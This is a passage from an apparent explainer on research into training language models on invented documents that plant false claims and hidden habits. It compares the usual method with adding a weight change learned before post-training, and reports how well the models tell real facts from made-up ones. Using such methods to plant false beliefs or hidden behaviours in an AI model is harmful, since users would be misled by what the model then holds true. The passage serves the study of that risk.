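The timing of the training matters as well. Researchers usually add their documents after *post-training*, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the version from before that stage on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

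$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{assistant}}+\Delta_{\text{documents}}.$$

For the five false claims, this kept the separation at about 81 points, compared with 67 for the usual method, although the model believed the claims slightly less. For the hidden habits, Harry Potter's score rose to 25% instead of 55%.

They also trained one model on the documents before a small but complete round of post-training. The model ended up treating the entities invented in the documents as real, but its score for unrelated made-up things was only 5 points above that of a comparison model. Of these experiments, this one is closest to how models are normally trained on fiction, since novels are part of the training text used before a model becomes an assistant. Experiments that add invented facts to a finished assistant may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary training on fiction weakens a model's ability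 to tell what is real.
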